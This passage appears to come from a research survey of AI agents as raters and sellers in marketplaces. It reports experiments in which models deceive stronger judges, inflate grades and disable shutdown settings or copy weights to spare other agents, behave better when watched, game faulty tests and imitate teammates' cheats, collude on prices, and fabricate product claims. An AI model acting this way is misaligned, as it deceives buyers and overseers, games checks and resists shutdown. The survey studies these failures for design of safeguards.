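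The Llama model deceived judges that were much stronger than it, even though Liu and colleagues had added a rule against manipulation to the judges' instructions. A rater's greater ability is therefore not enough to protect it. Overoptimisation normally shows up as a fall in the true score, but it did not here because the model that supplied the "true" score had the same weakness as the judge used in training.

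### A preference for related models

The models in these training experiments learned to exploit their raters' weaknesses. Many other experiments measure a bias in the rater without training an agent to exploit it.

One such bias is self-preference, the tendency of model raters to favour their own writing. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether raters also favour other models that have learned from their writing. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answered 30,000 requests, and the researchers trained small "student" models to imitate each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another.

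The preference leakage score measures how much better students do with the judge they learned from than with the other judge. If each of two students wins 60% of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 40% of those judged by the other student's teacher, the score is 20%. A student that writes better would win with both judges, so the score mostly cancels out differences in quality.

| Teachers and judges compared | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
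|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

All the large effects involve Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may have had similar preferences, in which case neither would score its own student much higher than the other's. The effect also weakened as the judge became less closely related to the teacher. For GPT-4o and Gemini, it fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judge was a close relative of the teacher, and to 2.8% when the judge came from a different generation of the same family.

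The judges were poor at recognising their own students' answers, so deliberate favouritism is an unlikely cause. Style explains more of the effect. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits while keeping the meaning, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Correcting the judges' scores with a separate set of examples also helped, but changing their instructions did not.

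Training on the judge's writing had a much larger effect than training on its preferences. When Li and colleagues trained student models on each judge's choices between pairs of answers, the leakage score was only 5.2%. A merchant built on a model that learned from the buyer's model might therefore have an advantage that neither company intended. The size of this advantage in practice is less clear. On a public leaderboard judged by GPT-4, three models related to GPT-4 ranked on average 1.33 places higher than on one based on human votes, but three models are too few to settle the question. The large models in the main experiment date from 2024, and their successors may behave differently.

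### Seeing other raters' opinions

Buyers on a marketplace usually see earlier reviews before they write their own. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) tested how others' opinions affect a model rater. A model answered a factual question, read the views of six simulated peers, and answered again. Judges scored the second answer twice, once without seeing the peers' views and once with them. Since the answer was identical, any consistent difference in the scores came from the judge.

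On questions about common misconceptions, Mistral-7B gave higher scores when all the peers were right and lower scores when all were wrong. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse, and Qwen2.5-7B hardly changed. These results show that an agent's rating can depend on what the rater has read about other agents' views. They don't show which judges conformed to the peers' views, because the analysis doesn't account for whether the answer being scored agreed with the peers. A marketplace could avoid this dependence by collecting each rating before revealing the others.

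Guerra and colleagues also tested whether judges could tell correct answers from wrong ones. Four open-weight judges scored the correct answer and a wrong answer to each of 1,500 questions on a scale from 1 to 5. Without the correct answer to refer to, the judges gave correct answers an average of 3.91 and wrong ones 2.32, a gap of 1.59 points. When they had it, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, and the gap grew to 3.30.

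A reference would help less with ordinary answers than this improvement suggests. Judges in the second condition were comparing the correct answer with a copy of itself, which is much easier than recognising the same fact in different words. The buyer's agent usually has no reference for a claim of organic cotton, so the 1.59-point gap is more relevant there. That gap came from questions whose answers a judge might already know.

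### Generous scores for weak papers

Model raters can also be too lenient. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences, ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. Its scores averaged 6.86 out of 10, compared with 5.70 for the human reviewers, even though its prompt included instructions to be critical and an example paper for each score. The model had no relationship with the papers' authors, so this differs from leniency towards a known partner.

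Weak papers gained the most. At ICLR, the model scored papers with a human average of 3.5 2.48 points higher than humans did, while it scored those with an average of 7.5 0.34 points lower. Part of this pattern is probably a statistical artefact. A paper that averaged 3.5 may have had unusually harsh reviewers, so any new reviewer would tend to give it a higher score. The artefact cannot explain why the model gave higher scores overall.

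The model gave a score of at least 5 to 479 of 500 papers that ICLR had rejected. Zhu and colleagues treated 5 as good enough for a poster. They had set this threshold low so that at least 95% of accepted posters would meet it on their human scores, and some of the rejected papers probably met it with human reviewers too. Even so, a conference that applied this threshold to the model's scores would have accepted almost every paper.

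Telling the model to be a tough evaluator lowered its average score from about 6.8 to 5.8, but it then gave 73% of the papers exactly 6, so the scores did not distinguish most of the papers from one another. Zhu and colleagues also found that authors could raise their scores by altering a paper to manipulate the model.

### Why more raters help less than expected

If raters had different weaknesses, the others on a panel could outvote one rater's mistake. In the example with a thousand answers, a second rater that didn't overrate the same feature would expose the bad answer by giving it a lower score. But if every rater gives that answer a 10, a panel of a hundred will still pick it.

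Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes that would be equally informative is

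$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

Kohli found a correlation (φ) of 0.391 between the judges' errors, which makes nine judges equivalent to only 2.18 independent ones. If the errors were unrelated, φ would be 0 and the nine would count as nine. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise the equivalent number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9% of the time.

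The panel scored 72.0% on these questions, and the best single judge scored 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But someone choosing a judge in advance would not know which one to pick, because Qwen3-32B did best on the first set and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second. In a test of product labels, *SynthAVE* (2026) found that a panel of 21 judges was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes but still outperformed every member. A panel can therefore be a sensible choice even though its agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

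Choosing more varied judges helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model family, the style of instructions or the random seed used in training does not eliminate shared errors. A listing that exploits one model's error may also work on others, as the small Llama model's outputs did, so a seller may not need to know which model a buyer uses.

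Some shared errors are innocent, because hard questions defeat everyone. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, correct for this. For models *i* and *j* and *T* questions, their main index is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t\,(Y_{i,t}Y_{j,t} - p_{i,t}\,p_{j,t})$$

*Y* is 1 if the model gets question *t* wrong and 0 otherwise, *p* is its expected failure rate at that level of difficulty, and *a* is the share of other models that answer correctly. Suppose two models each fail 10% of the time on easy questions. If their errors were independent, they would both fail on 1% of those questions. If they both fail on 6%, the extra five percentage points suggest a shared blind spot. A second index measures how often two models choose the same wrong option, after adjusting for how often models in general choose it.

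Kuai and colleagues applied both indices to 18 models and used three of them as judges. The more a judge's errors overlapped with those of the model it was judging, the more likely it was to approve that model's wrong answers. The rank correlation was about 0.5 on new multiple-choice questions and 0.45 on mathematics problems. A rater may therefore be most likely to approve an agent's mistakes when it would have made the same ones.

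Kuai and colleagues raised the accuracy of a three-judge panel from 84.7% to 88.2% by giving less weight to judges with overlapping errors. Weighting the judges by accuracy alone reached 88.1%, so correcting for shared errors added almost nothing.

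## Experiments on whether models inflate each other's scores

An AI agent may score its supplier differently if it knows that a bad rating would shut the supplier down. Giving a high score to spare the supplier, with nothing to gain, is leniency. Copying something it has seen other agents get away with is imitation. When two agents score each other highly because both profit, they are colluding. All three can produce the same five-star rating, but they need different remedies. As on human marketplaces, hiding scores does more against collusion than against leniency.

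### Grading a model that faces shutdown

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues tested leniency by having one model grade another that would be shut down if its grade was too low. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes the set-up. The grader works for a fictional company, OpenBrain, and marks 20 answers by a second agent. Company policy is to shut down any agent that averages below a threshold, usually 80%. In another scenario, the grader reads a year of the second agent's revenue and costs and assigns a grade from A to C. The accounts show losses, which call for a C, and a C leads to shutdown.

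A grader can save another agent by lying about one answer. An agent with 15 correct answers out of 20 scores 75% and fails, but if the grader marks one wrong answer as right, the agent scores 80% and survives. The grader has no instruction to protect the other agent.

The grader also reads a summary of 47 earlier rounds of trust games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, with the agent. The summary gives a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a good history, 5.2 for a mixed one and 2.1 for a bad one. The games were unrelated to the work under review, so the history should not affect an honest grade.

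The researchers measured inflation as the share of runs in which the grader gave a failing agent a passing score, minus the same share in runs that didn't mention shutdown. If a grader passes the agent in 40 of 100 runs with the shutdown policy and in 15 of 100 without it, the measured inflation is 25 percentage points. The subtraction removes the effect of ordinary mistakes and general leniency, such as GPT-5-mini's high scores for weak conference papers.

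All eight models in the study protected other agents in some way, though not all did so by inflating scores. In *From Safety Risk to Design Principle*, Dietrich (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 inflated scores moderately, whatever the history. Gizmodo's *LLMs Will Protect Each Other if Threatened, Study Finds* reports that GLM 4.7 inflated scores most consistently. In *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, Kahn (2026) describes how Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct. Some graders scored accurately when they believed people were watching but inflated scores otherwise.

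The models also disabled shutdown settings and copied the other agent's parameters to another server. The widely quoted rates of 97% and 99.7% refer to these acts, not to inflated scores.

Claude Haiku 4.5 often refused the task openly and argued that the other agent deserved an appeal. On a marketplace, such a refusal would show up as a missing rating, as when disappointed eBay buyers leave no feedback. In a smaller experiment, described in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang put four models in charge of shutdown decisions. Depending on the model, they overrode the decision, refused to take part or complied fully. Protecting other agents is therefore common among these models but not universal.

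The models protected agents with a bad history, but they protected cooperative agents more. If this also holds in a market, a merchant's agent would be most lenient towards suppliers it has dealt with successfully, even when the latest order was poor.

### Reluctance to harm or loyalty among AIs

Another team later repeated the experiments with five of the models: GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. In most scenarios, the models again gave more protection to agents that had a better history. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Google may have changed Gemini in the meantime, since the original researchers also got different results when they reran it with the same set-up.

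Chance may also explain some of the differences. The replication reports 50 runs per condition in its text but 100 in a table. With 50 runs each, two measurements of the same 50% rate will differ by 10 points or more about a third of the time. The replication is therefore much stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

Its most informative test replaced the second agent with a human employee, whom the company would dismiss for a low score. Everything else stayed the same, including the history of trust games. Dawn Song, who led the original research, had told Kahn in April that her team had not yet studied this case. Across four models, the replication found no significant difference between leniency towards the employee and towards the AI. The graders' reports treated the employee as a person in at least 99.8% of runs, so the graders had noticed the change.

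The graders were as lenient with the human as with other AIs, which suggests reluctance to harm whoever receives the grade rather than loyalty to AIs. Human employers are similarly reluctant to give remote workers bad scores. Samples of this size could still miss a modest preference for AIs or humans. Reluctance to harm also doesn't explain why the scores depend on how the agent treated the grader earlier, since an uncooperative agent loses just as much from a shutdown. The graders may feel less obliged to spare an agent that treated them badly, or may simply write what a person in their position would write.

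Nobody knows what causes this behaviour. Kahn's possible explanations include role-playing, patterns in the training data and safety training that taught models too broad an idea of harm. The cause matters less for the reliability of ratings than the behaviour itself. In the model of Filippas and colleagues, raters hide bad work when they feel enough of the ratee's loss. Some language models act as if they feel part of that loss, so their ratings could inflate for the same reason. It is uncertain how strong this effect would be in a market, because a bad review usually loses a merchant some orders rather than ending its existence.

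More capable models may be less lenient. In the replication, larger models in the Qwen3.5 family, which ranged from 2 to 397 billion parameters, generally protected the other agent less. However, the decline was uneven, and the comparison combined all the protective behaviours.

The human test also affects the choice of remedy. Dietrich works on TRUST, a system in which three AI agents assess political statements and a supervising model combines their verdicts. The proposed remedy there is to remove model names from everything the supervisor reads, so that it cannot favour a model it recognises, but nobody has yet measured whether this works. If graders are just as lenient towards a human as towards another model, hiding names may achieve little. Hiding the consequences of a score seems more promising because, in the experiments, inflation means the extra leniency graders show when they know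 about the shutdown. But this would be hard on a marketplace, where any capable agent can work out that good ratings bring orders.

### Rating one another with nothing at stake

Models also rate one another differently when they see names, even if no one stands to lose from a low score. In *AGENTS-AS-PEERS*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write 35 questions each, answer all 420, and score every answer from 1 to 10. This produced 55,440 ratings (12 × 420 × 11), excluding those that models gave their own answers.

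The models graded the answers three times: once with names visible and the answers in random order, once with names hidden and the order fixed, and once with names hidden and the order random. Comparing the first and third rounds isolates the effect of names. Visible names raised some models' scores and lowered others', so the models did not all favour their peers. Even with names hidden, most models scored their own answers higher than the other models did.

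In the fixed order, the model in the first position also scored 0.39 points higher than it did in random order. Since the same model always came first, the experiment can't separate the advantage of the position from something particular to that model's answers.

Despite these biases, models' average peer ratings correlated strongly with their accuracy. Margalit and colleagues ran the same procedure on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions with known answers. The correlation between a model's average peer rating and its accuracy was 0.90, compared with 0.54 for models' ratings of themselves. On school mathematics problems, the correlation with peer ratings was 0.87. Peer ratings were less reliable for individual answers to the questions that the models had written, where their correlation with one human annotator's ratings was 0.52.

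These results are encouraging for peer rating, with two reservations. A model can often check an arithmetic answer or recognise a misconception, but it can't check whether a merchant's cotton is organic. The models also had no incentive to rate strategically. Margalit and colleagues point out that where models do have an incentive, leaving out self-ratings does not remove it, because a model can still improve its own rank by marking down its competitors.

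The judges also differed in severity, but correcting for this barely changed the ranking because the same judges rated every model. Merchants in a marketplace don't all have the same judges, so a merchant whose customers use a lenient model would look better than an equally honest merchant whose customers use a strict one.

Names affected code reviews as well. *Do LLMs have opinions about other LLMs* gave three open-weight models identical Python code under different author names and asked whether to merge it or test it first. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b became more cautious whenever it saw a name, though least with OpenAI's models. It was harshest on Google's Gemma models, whose names changed 34 of its 126 decisions from merging to testing. Qwen3.6-27B preferred Anthropic's models and ranked its own family last. None of the reviewers consistently favoured models from its own country.

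Qwen's reactions to names reversed when the instructions were in Polish instead of English. The reviewers seem to have learned unstable prejudices about particular models, which is a different problem from solidarity among AIs. The experiment used only 63 pairs of clean and faulty programs, with the reviewers' reasoning turned off, so it is weak evidence of how often names would sway a careful reviewer.

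### Cheating that spreads by example

Agents can also learn from the verdicts that others receive. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round in which it submitted work. Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed. The instructions prohibited code tailored to particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting a correct program that failed or reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that passed, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

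An automatic check labelled programs as accepted if they passed the visible tests and rejected if they didn't, so it accepted cheating programs and rejected honest ones. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Among agents in teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see their teammates' work.

Vaid traced most of this difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the 68 lone agents that read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of the 68 team agents that did not read it. Telling agents how to get their code accepted was enough to make many of them break an explicit rule.

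From the second round, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier programs. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat, because a problem that tempted one agent to cheat was likely to tempt the next. In another experiment, Vaid avoided this difficulty by planting zero to three accepted cheats in the record. The table shows how many agents then cheated.

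| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead. This may not hold for other Claude models or other tasks, since Vaid cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. About 80% of the agents in Vaid's experiments ran on GPT-5.6-luna, and most of the remaining figures describe that model alone.

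Rejecting the cheat did surprisingly little to stop agents from cheating. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, the share of agents that cheated fell from 96% to 68%. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat.

Vaid offers two explanations. An accepted cheat may act as permission, which would explain why changing only the label changed behaviour. A cheat also supplies a method, because it contains code that passes a test no honest program can pass. That code is just as useful if the cheat was rejected. In one experiment with agents working alone, seeing an anonymous cheat raised the number who cheated from 4 to 12 out of 60. Attributing the cheat to a teammate whose work had passed made no further difference, which favours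 the second explanation. Both probably contribute, in proportions that depend on the set-up.

Agents were also more likely to cheat after seeing honest teammates fail. In one experiment, only 2 of 314 agents (0.6%) with an empty record cheated, compared with 14% of those that had seen six honest teammates fail the faulty test.

Cheating sometimes carried over to new problems. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents who had seen a cheat accepted on one problem cheated on the next, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the effect therefore disappeared when the conversation ended, as expected when a model's parameters have not changed.

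Vaid also placed one persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours, without any labels. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds, but on the second, no agent copied the cheater. Cheating can therefore spread widely without approval, but whether it does depends heavily on the task.

Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early enough. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82% did when the system had already accepted it. In a test with unlabelled work and one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 with one warning, and 2 with two.

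These experiments show imitation among agents that did not rate one another or gain from a teammate's cheating. The results still matter for peer ratings because merchants can read their rivals' listings and see how well buyers rate them. A five-star listing that falsely claims to be organic cotton shows other merchants what to write and that it works. If a platform penalises the listing but leaves it on display, other merchants may still learn from it. Removing it might work better, though Vaid did not test this.

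### Collusion for mutual gain

Some of the best-known evidence that language models can collude comes from pricing experiments. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pricing agents compete for the same customers. They told the agents to pursue long-run profit and did not mention collusion, and the agents could not message each other. The agents still settled on prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high the prices went.

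*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), by Agrawal and colleagues, studied sellers in a market where buyers and sellers both keep posting offers. Sellers colluded more when they could message one another, but the pricing experiment suggests that agents can also collude without communicating if they meet repeatedly and can see their rivals' prices.

Like price collusion, trading ratings requires agents to deal with each other repeatedly and be able to trace each other's scores. Prices are usually public, but a platform can hide who gave each rating, so evidence of price collusion is most relevant to markets where ratings are traceable.

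*Evaluating Reputation Systems for Agent Mediated e-Commerce* (2013) lists two agents giving each other abnormally high ratings, or a group giving them to a single agent, among the standard attacks on reputation systems.

*When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) comes closer to testing such trades with language models by simulating scientific peer review with collusion rings, where access depends on review scores. This makes reviewers competitors, and collusion and sabotage then reinforce each other. When papers are assigned at random, reviewers are less likely to receive a partner's paper as the conference grows, but letting them bid for papers removes this protection. Most marketplaces resemble the bidding system, since buyers and sellers choose whom to deal with.

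The language-model agents also committed sabotage that was linked to ring membership and that a model of their payoffs did not predict. In some versions of the experiment the ring had a joint goal, and in others each member's goal concerned only its own papers. The versions with a joint goal can show how colluding raters behave, but not whether two agents would start trading scores unprompted.

None of the other rating experiments gives agents both the opportunity and an incentive to make such a trade. In the shutdown scenarios, the agent under review cannot rate its grader. Margalit and colleagues' models all rate one another, but gain nothing from a high score. A direct test would have two agents rate each other over many deals and reward both for high ratings, without hinting that they could trade them. Hiding the scores in half of the runs would help separate collusion from leniency.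 If the agents were colluding, inflation should fall when neither could see what the other gave, whereas lenient agents would have no reason to change their scores.

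## Simulated markets in which reputation is at stake

In a simulated market, researchers can give an AI seller a reputation to lose and count every false claim it makes. Yang and colleagues built a marketplace with products from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands, where merchants rewrote their listings every round. Buyers could not check the claims, so the researchers tested whether the threat of a lower star rating would keep the listings honest.

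### Asking merchants to be honest

The simplest remedy is to tell merchants to list an attribute only if the product has it. Under competitive pressure, merchants given this instruction still fabricated 63–80% of the attributes they added. Yang and colleagues tried six wordings, including an ethical appeal and a checklist. When merchants were also told to beat their competitors, the fabrication rate ranged from 43% to 93%, compared with 82–99% when the instructions didn't mention honesty.

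Only a warning that false claims would draw complaints and lower the merchant's reputation reduced fabrication much. With that warning, the fabrication rate fell to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but was still 72% for Llama 3.3 and 81% for Gemma 3.

Much of the competitive pressure came from the instructions. One version gave merchants the "ONLY objective" of beating competitors on attractiveness. Another ended with "Ignore generic disclaimers", which a model could easily apply to the honesty rule. The experiment therefore shows which of two conflicting orders these models followed. It is weaker evidence that competition alone would make a merchant ignore a clear instruction to be honest.

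When AI buyers were shown an honest listing and one padded with false claims for the same product, all four models chose the padded one at least 80% of the time. They had been told to judge by the listed attributes and price and had no way to check either listing, so these choices don't show that they are unusually gullible.

### A penalty based on complaints

The platform can't verify claims, so it relies on the complaint rate, *D*. Let *r* be the merchant's reputation, which runs from 0 to 1 and appears to the merchant as up to five stars. Under the rule that Yang and colleagues propose, reputation falls each round by

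$$P = c\,(1+\lambda r)\,\max(0,\; D-\tau)$$

and recovers by a fraction ρ of its distance from 1.

The threshold τ is the complaint rate the platform forgives. The platform uses the merchants with the fewest complaints to estimate the rate of mistaken complaints against an honest merchant, then sets τ a little higher, at 7.5% in the simulation. This works as long as nearly honest merchants are the largest group.

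The factor 1 + λ*r* penalises a trusted merchant more for the same complaint rate, to make up for the lighter scrutiny that trusted merchants receive. In the simulation λ is about 3.6, which assumes that a misled buyer is 4.6 times as likely to complain about a merchant with no reputation as about one with a perfect reputation. The platform can't work out this ratio from complaints alone, so it has to assume it or pay for audits. The remaining number, *c*, sets the overall severity of the penalty.

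Suppose two merchants each have 4.5 stars (*r* = 0.9), and take *c* = 1 and ρ = 0.1 for illustration. The honest merchant draws complaints from 5% of its buyers. That is below τ, so it pays nothing and its reputation recovers slightly, to 0.91. The dishonest merchant draws complaints from 15% and loses

$$1 \times (1+3.6\times 0.9)\times(0.15-0.075) \approx 0.32$$

After recovering 0.01, it has a reputation of 0.59, or about three stars. A newcomer with *r* = 0.2 and the same complaints would lose only 0.13.

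A flat penalty of *c* times *D*, with the same numbers, would lower the honest merchant's reputation by 0.05 every round. Its reputation would settle at 0.5, where recovery balances that loss, so mistaken complaints alone would leave it with two and a half stars. The simulation showed the same weakness on a smaller scale. Honest merchants kept all their sales under the new rule, 96% under three established reputation formulas, and 91% under a strong flat penalty. Without the threshold, they kept 89% under the new rule, the lowest share of any rule.

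The threshold also lets merchants get away with a little lying. If 30% of misled buyers and 5% of satisfied ones complain, a merchant can mislead a tenth of its buyers before complaints reach 7.5%. Yang and colleagues told some merchants that such a tolerance existed, without saying where it lay, and instructed them to make as many false claims as possible without exceeding it. The merchants far exceeded it, fabricating 47–77% of the attributes they added, and their reputations collapsed. They misled 24–35% of buyers, whereas a merchant that calculated perfectly would have misled 2.3%.

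A more capable cheat might therefore do less damage under this rule, because it would stop at the threshold. But a cheat can safely lie more often as complaints become less reliable. If 20% of satisfied buyers complained, even the perfectly calculated strategy would mislead 12.5% of buyers. The rule doesn't work at all against lies that buyers never discover.

### The note that changed the merchants' conduct

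The penalty was meant to make honesty pay, but merchants may not notice that it does. In the main experiment, their instructions were to maximise long-run sales, and mentioned that sales depended on reputation. Nothing said that false claims would lower it. When a merchant's score fell, the software could add a note to its instructions. Yang and colleagues compared four groups:

| Group | Penalty for complaints | Note |
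|---|---|---|
| A | No | None |
| B | No | Neutral note about reviewing the listing |
| C | Yes | Neutral note |
| D | Yes | Note about the fall in reputation and sales |

The neutral notes in groups B and C appeared at the same moments as the notes in group D. Fabrication barely differed between A and B, so being asked to review the listing had little effect. It barely differed between B and C either, so the penalty alone did not make merchants more honest, even though they could see their stars falling. In group D, where the note stayed in place after the first fall, the fabrication rate was lower than in group B by 0.57 for Gemma and 0.62 for Llama, the two heaviest fabricators, and by 0.17 and 0.34 for the other two models.

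Yang and colleagues call the result self-interested honesty, since merchants gave up false claims only when the claims lost them sales. The wording of the note suggests that the merchants were instead following an instruction. The note contained an order to reverse whatever the merchant had changed in its last listing, on the grounds that the change was hurting it, so the merchant did not have to work out why its sales had fallen or decide how to respond. Versions of the note that appeared every round made merchants honest even when lying carried no penalty. The text therefore seems to have caused most of the honesty, while the penalty determined when the text appeared.

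The note also had to stay in place. When it appeared only in the round after their reputation fell, merchants became honest, regained their reputation and began fabricating again. With the lasting note, fabrication stayed at about 20% for Llama and 16% for Gemma. Explaining the link between false claims, complaints and sales in every round worked less well. Merchants often gave that link as a reason to remove claims, but fabrication remained near 50%.

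A platform can impose the penalty, but the merchant's owner usually controls its instructions. An owner who wants to recover lost sales has reason to add such a note, and just as much reason to add one about staying just under the complaint threshold. Every merchant in the comparison of reputation rules had the note, so the comparison doesn't show how well the penalty would work without it. Even without the note, the penalty would steer buyers away from low-rated merchants that lie.

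All four models were old by late 2026. Newer ones may connect a falling score with a false claim without help, and may find the threshold more accurately. Models also differ widely in how often they lie, so these fabrication rates are a poor guide to how often current merchants would.

### Experts who choose what the customer needs

A mechanic who replaces a working part can still leave the customer satisfied. Economists call services like car repair credence goods, meaning that the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, often even after the sale. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated such a market with GPT-5.1 playing four experts and four customers.

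Each customer is equally likely to have a small or a serious problem, and gains 10 if an expert solves it. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both kinds. The expert can under-treat by giving the cheap treatment for a serious problem, over-treat by giving the expensive one for a small problem, or overcharge by billing for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one. A customer who stays away receives 1.6.

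In single encounters, all customers stayed away from experts who had no stated objective or were told to maximise their own payoff. Over 16 rounds, competition pushed prices down and most customers came back. In half of these markets, customers could recognise experts from earlier rounds, which was the only form of reputation because nobody published ratings. The table compares the results with a 2011 laboratory experiment on people by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, which used nearly the same rules.

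| Experts | Serious problems under-treated: experts anonymous | Serious problems under-treated: experts recognisable | Customer income per round: experts anonymous | Customer income per round: experts recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% | 1.21 | 0.94 |
| AI, no stated objective | 99.8% | 87% | 1.61 | 2.87 |
| AI, own payoff | 100% | 100% | 2.50 | 0.87 |
| AI, fairness | 2% | 5% | 5.55 | 4.42 |
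| AI, joint payoff | 6% | 3% | 6.23 | 6.42 |

Being recognisable made experts with no stated objective somewhat more honest and raised their customers' income. When experts were told to maximise their own payoff, being recognisable did not change how often they under-treated, and customers ended up worse off than if they had stayed out of the market. Instructions about whose interests to serve mattered far more than reputation did. Experts told to maximise the joint payoff charged so little that they lost money for their owners.

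These customers had enough information to punish under-treatment, because they saw that they had paid and gained nothing. They kept returning anyway if the price was low. They also failed to see what prices implied about an expert's incentives. If experts must bill for the treatment they give, then at prices of 3 and 7 an expert earns 1 from either treatment and has no reason to choose the wrong one. At prices of 3 and 5, the expert still earns 1 from the cheap treatment but loses 1 on the expensive one, so a customer with a serious problem should expect to get the cheap one. GPT-5.1 customers preferred the lower prices.

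The weak effect of reputation is partly what theory predicts. The market had a known end after 16 rounds, and a known last round undermines reputation just as it undermines trades of inflated ratings. Reputation might have a stronger effect in a market with no fixed end. Erlei and Meub also ran only 15 markets for each combination of conditions, with one model on both sides, so the finding that customers of self-interested experts lost out needs to be replicated with other models.

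### When owners can replace an identity

In the markets where customers recognised them, those experts could not change their names between rounds. The owner of a real agent can abandon a name with a bad reputation, copy a successful agent, or keep the name and change the system behind it. Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation is unsuited to governing AI agents. They list eight conditions reputation depends on, including a lasting identity that is hard to replace, behaviour that stays similar over time, memory of past penalties, and sensitivity to those penalties. People roughly meet these conditions because each person has one body and one history.

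Suppose the pyjama merchant's owner replaces its model with a cheaper one that invents more attributes. The page still shows the 4.8 stars that the old model earned. A competitor could also imitate a trusted merchant by sending it many requests and training another model on the answers. The copy would behave similarly at first but have no record of its own, and its owner could then alter it to cheat.

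Karten, Crow and Jin (2026), in *Agent Bazaar*, tested what happens when a dishonest seller discards identities with poor ratings. Twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve AI buyers over 50 rounds. A single fraudster controlled some of the sellers and advertised poor cars as good ones. Whenever the share of positive votes for one of its identities fell below 30%, it replaced that identity with a new one that started at 80%.

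When the fraudster ran three of the twelve identities, it took less than 5% of revenue. When it ran nine, it took 10–17%, depending on the buyers' model, and trade fell by about 40% as buyers declined more offers. Buyers avoided much of the fraud even though identities with bad ratings kept disappearing. They could have avoided more, since honest sellers had near-perfect ratings and the fraudster's averaged 40–50%. Telling buyers to compare the price, description and rating cut the fraudster's share by roughly another 30% when it ran six identities. Lowering the generous starting rating of 80% would make new identities less useful to a fraudster, but it would also hurt honest newcomers.

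The fraudster in that market had instructions to cheat. Gatta and colleagues instead ask when a calculating agent would choose to, using a mathematical model without language models. An honest agent earns a fee *f* on each dollar of business that its reputation attracts. It can also cheat once, take a share θ of the business currently in its hands, and continue with a damaged reputation. Since a better reputation brings more business, it raises both the future fees and the amount available to steal. If reputation changes slowly, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation when

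$$\theta > \frac{f}{1-\delta}$$

where δ is again the weight on the next period relative to the current one. With a fee of 6% and δ of 0.9, all present and future fees on a steady dollar of business are worth 60 cents. An agent able to steal 70 cents of it becomes more tempted as its reputation improves. With δ of 0.95, the fees are worth 1.20 dollars and a better reputation strengthens honesty. The formula gives only the direction of the change. Whether cheating pays also depends on the cost of restarting and on how much the agent can earn afterwards.

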